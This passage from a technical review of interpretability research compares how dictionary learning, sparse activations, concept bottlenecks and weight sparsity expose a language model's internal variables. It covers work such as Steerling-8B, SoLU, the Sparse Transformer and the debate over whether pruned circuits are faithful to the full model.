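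Each active latent in such a model raises or lowers the score by a definite amount, so the score is easy to explain if the latents are labelled correctly. The labels can become wrong during training, even though the encoder is frozen. Suppose a latent responds to politeness in the original Llama, and people in the training data prefer both polite answers and long ones. Training could alter the earlier layers so that long answers also activate this latent. The score would become more accurate, but the label "politeness" would now be wrong. Researchers can guard against this by labelling the latents again after training, using examples from the trained model.

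### A large model trained on a list of concepts

Lai and Heimersheim included an SAE's losses in the network's own training objective. No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a large language model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark cite one other joint-training study, by Lai and Huang (2024), which also used a toy model. Some larger models, such as those in *TopK Language Models* (2025), have sparsity built into their layers but are trained without a dictionary penalty.

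*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents the most similar large-scale model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Before training it, the company compiled more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label text with them. It then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens to predict both masked tokens and the concept labels.

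Just before the output, a concept module splits the activation vector into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of learned directions for the labelled concepts, each weighted from 0 to 1 by how strongly the concept is present. The second, û, is a similar sum for a larger set of unlabelled concepts. The third, ε, is the remainder. The last step, from h to the score of each possible token, is linear, so every score is a sum of contributions from individual concepts and the remainder.

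Madsen and colleagues stress that this accounting is exact, but it would be exact even for useless concepts, because ε makes up any difference. The important questions are how much of a prediction passes through k̂ and whether the concepts there match their labels. Training randomly drops parts of ε so that the model cannot rely on it, which encourages more of the prediction to pass through k̂.

The second is harder to ensure because of concept leakage. A model that predicts text from its own estimate of how strongly "sports" is present can improve its predictions by encoding other information in that number, such as someone's gender. Interventions on "sports" would still have the predicted effect on the output, but "sports" would not fully describe what the number encodes. To limit leakage, training at first replaces the model's estimates with the true labels, and later does so only some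 of the time.

The labels also leave open where in a passage a concept is active, because each applies to the whole passage. The model combines its estimates for the masked tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept. Three tokens with estimates of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. One token at 0.875 and two at zero give the same probability, so they fit the label equally well.

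Steerling-8B's reconstruction loss adjusts only the part of the module that produces û. Unlike the loss in joint training with an SAE, it never pushes the network's activations towards something that the dictionary can describe. The pressure on the network comes from the labels, and none of the four losses is a sparsity term.

In smaller models trained the same way, more computing power led to more accurate concept predictions and to a larger share of the output passing through concepts. This is good evidence that large networks can learn to use variables people choose for them, but not that they would have used those variables anyway, since training rewarded the model for predicting the labels and discouraged it from using the remainder.

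Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of ordinary networks are somewhat arbitrary, because training can produce many equally accurate networks with different mechanisms. A fixed list of concepts gives every training run the same interface. This helps anyone who wants to monitor or steer a model, but agreement between runs no longer tests whether the variables are real, because the list would produce agreement on the labelled concepts even if an ordinary network used quite different ones. The guarantee also covers only the final step, and Madsen and colleagues say that it does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

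### Joint training with planted variables

None of these studies could check a jointly learned dictionary against a correct answer. Nobody knew the right variables in the networks of Lai and Heimersheim, and people supplied the variables in Steerling-8B. Jermyn and colleagues planted features in toy networks and penalised activations, but those networks had no dictionary and did not model text.

The missing experiment is to generate text from known variables, train small language models on it with and without a dictionary penalty, and find out which variables each model uses. The text could use the nested features again, with A in 20% of texts and B in 5%, all of which also contain A. If A determines one later word and B determines another, a good model has to keep track of both.

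Researchers would then find the direction that represents A in texts without B, and remove it from the activations for texts that contain both. If the network still uses A as a single variable, it should get A's word wrong. If it has split A into "A without B" and "A with B", it doesn't use that direction in texts with B, so it should still get the word right. Repeating the intervention on networks trained without the penalty, from several random seeds, would show how often they split A anyway.

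Varying the strength of the penalty and the frequency of B would also help. Splitting A means one fewer active direction in each text that contains B, so the incentive to split grows as B becomes more common, and common subfeatures should cause splitting at a weaker penalty than rare ones. If L0 and the cross-entropy gap improved at penalties well below those that cause splitting, a moderate penalty could plausibly make existing variables easier to find. If splitting began at the same penalty as the improvement, some of the gain Lai and Heimersheim measured may have come from new variables.

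## Language models built with sparse activations

Designers can also build sparsity into the language model itself, without a dictionary or a list of concepts. They usually do this in the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. One matrix turns the token's vector into a value for each of many neurons, an activation function adjusts these values, and a second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original size. Sparse designs change the middle step so that only a few neurons are strongly active at once. Ideally, each neuron then serves as a latent, and nobody has to train an SAE to find it.

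### Softmax linear units

An early attempt was the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, defined as

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The fractions for all the neurons add up to 1, so raising one neuron's value lowers the outputs of the others. With four neurons, the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). Spreading a feature over several neurons also weakens it, so a feature keeps most of its strength only if it has a neuron to itself. The values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

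SoLU alone hurt performance about as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. Models with both changes performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size tested, up to 50 billion parameters.

Without knowing which model a neuron came from, evaluators spent a minute or two looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. They counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose from 33% to 42%. The evaluators saw 60 neurons from each model, so this nine-point gap is about one standard error and could be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored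 about halfway between the standard and SoLU models of that size, so SoLU did not cause the whole gain.

### How normalisation can hide superposition

Layer normalisation subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, so the result has the same length however weak the original activations were. It also applies a learned scale and offset, which the example below leaves out.

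Suppose a layer has eight neurons. Feature A uses only the first neuron, while feature B is spread over the first four.

| Feature present | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 3.55 on one, 0 on seven | 2.65 on one, −0.38 on seven |
| B | 2 on four neurons, 0 on four | 0.44 on four, 0 on four | 1 on four, −1 on four |

After SoLU, B activates the first neuron only 12% as strongly as A does. Someone looking at that neuron's strongest activations would see only A and call the neuron monosemantic. But after normalisation the vectors for A and B are equally long, so later layers can read B just as easily as A. Other features could use other groups of four neurons, and there are 70 such groups. The layer can therefore store more features than it has neurons, even though the activations researchers examine look sparse.

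This works best when no feature with its own neuron is present. When A and B occur together, the activations of B's other three neurons fall from 0.44 to 0.03, and B almost disappears even after normalisation. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models may have two tiers of features, where those spread across several neurons matter only when those with their own neurons are absent.

"Softmax Linear Units" points out that normalisation also cancels the softmax's denominator, because the denominator divides every activation by the same number and normalisation removes that change of scale. A model that used x × exp(x) in place of SoLU would behave identically. Large values would still gain relative to small ones, but the suppression that makes B look negligible would never affect the rest of the network.

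The direct evidence for hidden features is limited. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal, and the researcher knew whether each example came from before or after normalisation. The recovery in performance is also consistent with normalisation letting superposition back in, though normalisation might have helped training in other ways.

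Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. A neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, and designing a network so that strong activations are easy to interpret makes this more likely. A fair test of a sparse network should therefore include weak activations and examine what later layers receive.

Setting the weaker activations to exactly zero would stop normalisation from restoring them, but neurons could still have several meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

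They explain this with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and each determine a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

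Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes would not produce fully monosemantic language models, but their example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the model could represent three features with one neuron each and the fourth by no activity, and still predict perfectly. So a sparse layer also needs to be wide, and later designs usually are.

### On-or-off codes and sparse experts

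In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) eliminated weak activations. They took a trained model and replaced the output of each attention head or MLP with the sum of the k vectors most similar to it, chosen from a learned list of vectors called codes. Each code is either on or off, so the model can't encode information in how strongly a code is active. They then fine-tuned the whole model to predict well under this restriction.

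One test of the method used sequences from a machine with 100 known states, each followed by one of ten possible next states. The states were two-digit numbers, which the model saw one digit at a time. In a network that could use only one code at each point, some codes corresponded to individual states. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, set to detect as many occurrences, the figure was 70.5%. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another changed the model's predictions almost entirely to those expected from the new state. So in this case the sparse network relied on variables that matched the machine's states.

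But only 64% of the transitions generated by the network with these clear codes were valid, compared with 97% for the original network. A version with 128 codes active at each point reached 96%, but the tests of individual codes used only the network with one active code at each point. Some of that network's other codes represented a state combined with the digit that followed it. An MLP that can output only one code cannot output the state and the digit separately, so these combinations may reflect the restriction as much as the task.

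Wide layers take a lot of compute. A mixture of experts reduces it by giving each layer several MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) adds two further sources of sparsity. Its experts use a ReLU, which produces exact zeros, and its router prioritises the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons.

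They trained models on records of chess games, where the position on the board provides known variables. To compute their coverage score, they found the neuron that best detects each property of the board and averaged the F1 scores of these neurons. A dense model scored 0.356, an ordinary mixture of experts 0.424 and their own design 0.428. A SoLU model scored 0.306, despite SoLU's success with human evaluators.

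The added sparsity hardly affected coverage. Replacing GELU, a smooth activation function that rarely outputs exactly zero, with ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The added sparsity did improve a second score, for reconstructing the board from the neurons, from 0.734 for the ordinary mixture to 0.840. Most of that gain came from the ReLU, not the router. The comparison with the dense model also favours the mixtures of experts, because although both used 4,096 neurons per token, the mixtures had 16,384 in total and so more chances of containing a good detector for each property.

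*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) took the idea further by making each expert a single neuron with no activation function. A separate gating network selects the neurons, and the layer's computation is linear once they are selected. In a small model trained on children's stories, tokens with similar roles, such as characters' names, tended to activate similar sets of neurons. This is evidence only about sets of neurons, and the individual neurons may not have clear meanings.

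Making the MLP sparse can also move computation into attention. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on simple tasks and found that sparse experts could cause this shift, most clearly when the task was addition with carrying. Fixed random routing had nearly the same effect as learned routing. If a variable is missing from a sparse MLP, the network may therefore still be computing it in attention.

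### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined a wide MLP with a strict limit on activity. Their network has five layers and represents each token by 256 numbers. Its MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

For each token, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active. A neuron's key is the row of V_in that determines what it responds to, and its value is the column of V_out that it adds to the output when active. The network learned to predict text from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. It is one of 35 models trained to measure the trade-off between width and sparsity.

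Korznikov and colleagues ran an automated interpretability test, like those used on SAE latents, on 100 random neurons. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Dense, equal prediction loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |

Width alone explains little of this gain, since the wider dense network scored only 0.06 higher than the narrower one and their margins of error overlap. Most of it evidently came from the limit on activity. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

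The strict limit prevents the hiding that SoLU allowed, because every neuron outside the top eight contributes exactly zero. Neurons in the top eight can still activate weakly, but the test rarely included these weak activations because it picked active examples in proportion to their strength. One neuron in the fourth layer responds strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At about a tenth of its maximum strength, it also responds to "that" in "she heard that" and "it" in "Lily didn't like it". The neuron's label doesn't cover these weaker activations, although they add much less to the output.

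A feature could also be a combination of active neurons. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 8,192, so the network has plenty of room for such features, and a test of single neurons would miss them.

The dense networks may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied ordinary language models such as Gemma 3 4B. The neurons were about as interpretable as the latents of a transcoder, a sparse dictionary model that predicts an MLP's output from its input, when judged only by their strongest activations. They were noticeably less interpretable over their full range of activity. A fairer baseline for the Sparse Transformer would keep only the dense neurons' strongest activations, or use the latents of a dictionary trained on the dense network.

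### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues next looked for small circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could nearly reproduce it, using two measures:

faithfulness = probability with only the circuit's neurons left on ÷ original probability

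completeness = probability with only the circuit's neurons switched off ÷ original probability

A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.96 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness, where the ideal values are 1 and 0. Some of its neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one tracks the character's hunger, and others in later layers promote verbs, especially "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a large negative value sharply reduced the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate". This supports the hunger label, although a ReLU neuron can never become negative in normal use.

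They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In all, 15 of the 16 prompts had a circuit of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12. These circuits were sufficient for the prediction but not always necessary. Three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". With those three switched off, the network still gave "mirror" 91% of its original probability, so it evidently had other ways to reach the same word.

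As a control, the researchers switched off 11 random neurons, which hardly changed the probability of "eat". This control is weak if they drew the neurons from the whole network, because most of them would already have been inactive. With five layers and eight active neurons per layer for each token, a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 of the 40,960 neurons.

The circuits also leave out attention, which is not sparse in this network and keeps running when MLP neurons are switched off. A 12-neuron circuit is therefore a short description of only the MLPs' part in one prediction. Smithline and Mascioli's results are a reason to check how much attention contributes to these predictions.

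### Recovering known neurons

The Sparse Transformer makes it possible to test dictionary methods on a language model whose units researchers already know. If vᵢ is neuron i's value and aᵢ its activation, the output of the MLP is exactly

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂v₈₁₉₂

with at most eight nonzero amounts, none of them negative. This is just what an SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE to reconstruct y from y itself, and a transcoder to predict y from x, the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 latents and kept eight active, matching the true numbers. The test used the network's middle layer.

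They scored each dictionary by finding the learned direction closest to each neuron's value and averaging the cosine similarities, as in Conjecture's earlier test on planted features. The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. The transcoder also predicted the output more accurately, with a squared error of about 1% of the output's variance, compared with almost 4% for the SAE.

Neither the SAE nor the transcoder recovered the neurons completely. Their average cosines of 0.465 and 0.709 correspond to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. Among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.24 with it. If each neuron were either found exactly or matched only by chance, the SAE would have found about 30% of them and the transcoder about 62%. But approximate matches for nearly every neuron could produce the same averages.

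With the true directions and amounts, the SAE's error would have been zero, so it did not learn other directions because they gave a better description. Either training stopped at a poor solution or the encoder could not determine which neurons were active from their sum. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a TopK SAE recovered almost all planted features when they were equally common but fewer than half when some were much rarer. The Sparse Transformer's neurons also differ in how often they are active. Of two that the researchers show, one is active on 0.45% of tokens and the other on 0.01%.

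Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to the extra constraint of reproducing a computation. To see how this could work, suppose neurons A and B have perpendicular values a and b, and B is active only when A is more strongly active.

- On one input, A receives 1.0 and B receives 0.6, so the output is 1.0a + 0.6b.
- On another, A receives 1.0 and B receives −0.5. The ReLU sets B to zero, so the output is 1.0a.

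An SAE could replace b with a + b and still reconstruct both outputs exactly. The first becomes 0.4a + 0.6(a + b), and the second is still 1.0a. Its encoder can find the amount of a by subtracting the output's b component from its a component, which gives 0.4 for the first output and 1.0 for the second. The output alone gives no reason to prefer the true pair of directions.

A transcoder has to compute the same amounts from the MLP's input. Subtracting what B receives from what A receives gives 0.4 on the first input but 1.5 on the second, because B's negative value has not yet been set to zero. One matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU cannot correct this for all inputs. The true directions avoid this problem because one latent can copy A and another can copy B. Predicting the output from the input can therefore rule out directions that reconstruct the output well.

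The transcoder also had a more specific advantage because it has the same form as the MLP it was imitating and could in principle copy it exactly. Korznikov and colleagues tried to control for this by changing the number of active latents and the rule for choosing them, and the transcoder did better every time. But these changes affect only the selection step, and the transcoder still computes each latent from the input much as the MLP computes each neuron.

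Evidence from ordinary models suggests that the advantage extends beyond MLPs with a TopK rule. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents closely match single neurons, including about half of the active latents in late layers. They also trained transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At most dictionary sizes, most of the latents that reappeared across seeds matched neurons.

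However, many of those neurons respond to several unrelated things when their weaker activations are included. So a transcoder tends to find the units that a layer computes with, whether or not each unit has a single meaning. Its higher score on the Sparse Transformer is good evidence that it recovers these units better than an SAE, but the scores do not measure how well either method finds concepts.

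### What the "ground truth" is true of

Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons an operational ground truth because the MLP's output is exactly a sum of their values and because the neurons proved easy to interpret. The first reason is secure, since anyone can read the keys and values from the weights. It makes the neurons a proper standard for testing a method that claims to find the units of this MLP. The second reason rests on an average score of 0.866 over a sample of neurons, so some neurons may have mixed or badly described meanings.

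The neurons are therefore the sparse network's units. Many of them are probably also variables of the network, though some of its variables may be combinations of neurons or may exist only in attention. We don't know whether the neurons are also the data's variables, because nobody has a list of the factors behind GPT-4's stories. For example, one neuron responds to "sure" in sentences like "From that day on, Timmy always made sure". This neuron is useful for predicting the stories, but it need not correspond to anything GPT-4 used to write them.

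The answer key also does not apply to a dense network. The researchers trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of the sparse MLPs, but a dense network that learns from text alone might use other variables. The SAE scored poorly even though the activations had exactly the form it assumes, which is still a warning for work on dense networks. The transcoder's better score is harder to generalise, because the output of a dense MLP is not a sum of eight neurons' values.

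It is also unknown whether training the Sparse Transformer again would produce the same neurons. All 35 models used the same random seed and saw the data in the same order. The researchers repeated the recovery test with three seeds, but these changed only the SAEs and transcoders, which were always fitted to the same network. A second Sparse Transformer might score just as well on interpretability but divide the stories among its neurons quite differently. One could test this by training several from different seeds and comparing which tokens activate their neurons, since the weights of separately trained networks are not directly comparable.

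## Sparse weights, small circuits and whether the circuits are faithful

The Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons are active, but each neuron still reads all 256 numbers that represent a token and can add to all of them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained their networks, most of which have eight layers, to predict Python code written by GPT-4 models.

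### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues gradually tighten the limit on nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in their sparsest models. They start with a dense network and, after each training step, zero all but the largest weights in every matrix, keeping fewer and fewer, usually over the first half of training. Training still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one can return if its update makes it larger than a weight now in use. They also limit activations mildly, allowing a quarter of them at each point to be nonzero, and add a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

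Unlike a dictionary penalty, weight sparsity gives the network no external dictionary to adapt to, so researchers study the network's own neurons and channels. Leo Gao, who led the work, distinguishes sparse activations from sparse circuits in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In a sparse circuit, most features are not connected to most others, and sparse weights guarantee this if we treat the neurons and channels as the features.

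Even a perfect dictionary would not make the connections in a dense network sparse. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, features have to pass between layers through a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap. Two features that never affect each other in practice can then appear strongly connected. Researchers call these connections interference weights. With sparse weights, most connections are exactly zero, so researchers don't have to work out which ones to ignore.

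Limiting connections also favours different variables than a dictionary penalty does. In the earlier example with nested features A and B, splitting A into "A without B" and "A with B" lowered the dictionary penalty. Under a limit on weights, the same split is discouraged because every later neuron that uses A needs two connections instead of one. But if most neurons that read "French" also read "Paris", merging the two into a single channel would save connections. This inference from what each method counts has not been shown experimentally, but it suggests that weight sparsity is less likely to split variables and may be more likely to merge them.

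### Pruning the network to one task

A network with few connections can still be too large to understand as a whole, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part of the network that performs a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. One is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose whether to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

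A node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. The residual channels are the entries of the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node a switch and train the switches while the network's weights stay fixed. The loss is the task's prediction loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes still switched on. A deleted node is held at its average activation over the training data instead of at zero, a method called mean ablation. The same switches apply to every prompt and token, so they describe the resulting circuits as global, rather than explanations of one example. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which a model would reach by always giving the right token a probability of 86%.

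For each pair of model and task, the researchers run pruning 256 times to tune the search settings. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores to improve its calibration, and they say it is unclear whether this step is justified.

At equal prediction loss on ordinary code, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense one. Part of this difference may arise because Gao and colleagues measure size mainly in edges, and nearly every possible connection between two nodes in a dense network is an edge. Ten neurons that each read ten channels would have 100 edges in a dense network, but perhaps only ten or twenty in a sparse one. The sparse circuits therefore need not have 16 times fewer nodes.

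The pruned circuits are sufficient for their tasks in the sense that they reach the target loss when every other node is fixed at its average. To test whether the circuits are also necessary, the researchers ablated them while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance became much worse. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), makes the same two claims about the edges of the string-closing circuit.

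### Closing a string

That circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Understanding it requires knowing how an attention head works. The head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token up to that point. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query and copies information from them, called values.

The circuit works as follows:

1. When a string opens, the first MLP computes two quantities from the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes, so it records the type.
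2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

The network needs two quantities because the head must find an opening quote of either kind and then copy a value that differs between the two kinds.

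Some of the evidence comes from outside the task. When Gao and colleagues held the query constant across the whole training distribution, the prediction loss rose by only 0.000026. The channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, even in code unrelated to the task. But the researchers chose this channel as an especially clear example and say that not all nodes are like it.

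The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could have other functions, but 41 is few enough that someone might work out what these parts do without having a particular task in mind.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket-counting task, the network must close a list with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far, weighting them about equally, and writes the average to one residual channel. A second head uses that average as its query. If the average is low, nearly all of this head's attention goes to an attention sink, a built-in alternative to attending to any token, and the head outputs almost nothing. If the average is high enough, the head attends to real tokens and its output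 makes two closing brackets more likely.

The first head's output encodes the share of tokens that are opening brackets. Gao and colleagues say it encodes nesting depth, but the share matches depth only for lists of similar length with no other brackets nearby. The table gives an invented example in which the second head's threshold is 0.15.

| Text | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Circuit's answer |
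|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 25 | 2 | 0.08 | One bracket (wrong) |

Both kinds of mistake occurred in the real model. A code comment containing unmatched opening brackets made it close a flat list twice. When a nested list was long, the unpruned model closed it only once, and how often it failed depended closely on the activation of the channel that stores the average. (The same trick also works on dense models of similar ability, which the next section takes up.)

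This is stronger evidence than a low task loss after pruning. The researchers predicted the failures from the circuit and then found them on inputs they had not used to build it. Evidence of this kind is the highest of the six levels that Shi and colleagues describe. The result also shows that "true variable" can mean a variable in the data or the variable the network uses. Nesting depth is one of the data's variables, but the sparse network uses the density of opening brackets. An analyst who had only matched the channel to the nearest human concept would have labelled it "depth" and missed the failures.

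Gao and colleagues closely examined three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing some parts that seemed redundant and strengthening two activations to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without first knowing the task.

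### Nodes and weights with several functions

Weight sparsity did not make every node monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to a network however it is trained. Alternatively, the networks may be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with the millions of latents in large SAEs.

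Knowing when a node is active may also not be enough, because how strongly it activates can carry information. Some nodes in the bracket circuit take one value outside a list, another in a flat list and a third in a nested list. When the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, the circuits for some tasks still worked and others did not.

A circuit describes a node's function on one task, and the same node may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a single weight has one function over the whole training distribution. They removed one weight at a time from an MLP and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model used these places to write up to 100 short Python functions, each a rule for when the weight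 matters.

They tested each rule by running the model with the weight active only where the rule applied, and again with the weight active only where it did not. A rule passed if the first run recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, the second recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Keeping the weight active only at those tokens recovered all of the lost performance, and keeping it active only at other tokens recovered none.

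The rules then had to work on new text. In the strictest version of this test, a rule needed a reliably high average score over ten fresh samples. Drori (2026) trained two of the four models for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which replicates the OpenAI work using short stories.

| Model | Rule passes on the text used to write it | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten |
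|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights tested. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse model had about six times as many weights with a reliable rule.

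Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but they count weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. Their method also misses some weights that have a clear function, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, but 0.83 when they could refer to tokens up to eight positions back. Many weights also have so little effect on the loss that no rule could score reliably. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test.

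The rules state when a weight matters but not what it does. They can also show that a neuron with one label combines several functions. In the sparse story model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights increase its activity on those verbs, others reduce it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" describes the neuron's overall activity fairly well, but not the separate connections that produce it.

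### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori did the replication in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors AI safety researchers. It used two-layer models and three tasks in English:

- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- Indirect objects: continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name.
- Question marks: end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

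The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, two of the three did, by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, not edges, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from counting zero weights as missing edges. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested that they did not describe what the full models were doing.

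In one test, Drori made the pronoun task nonsensical by changing the correct next word to "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. No model trained on stories would continue "when leo went to the woods," in this way. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method does distinguish between the two tasks to some extent. But the nonsense circuit can't describe how the full model does the task, because the full model doesn't do it.

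Pruning could also remove a step that mattered. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because its remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an average over all tokens revealed the gender. On longer sentences, averaging should dilute the name's contribution, but attending to the name should not. The bracket circuit also used even attention, and there the failures on long lists confirmed it. A researcher who saw only the pruned circuits would find even attention in both and could not tell which circuit described the full model correctly.

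Some nodes changed their function after pruning. In a question-mark circuit, one node was negative on questions and near zero otherwise, which helped the circuit choose the punctuation. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In an indirect-object circuit, another node tracked the gender of the first name where the model chooses the pronoun, but it did not do this in the full model. A third node changed less. It was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one, so its value was higher for male names in both.

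The last test used new inputs. Drori pruned the model on the indirect-object task using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. There, a model can find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have been matching the first name.

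Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and analysed the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. All the runs pruned the same model with the same settings, yet many of the circuits had the wrong rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. This is the same identifiability problem that dictionaries have. Two subnetworks can fit the chosen examples equally well, and preferring the smaller one does not show which one the model uses. Including same-gender sentences would have ruled out this wrong rule, but a researcher has to think of the alternative before choosing examples to exclude it.

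### How deleting nodes can improve a circuit's score

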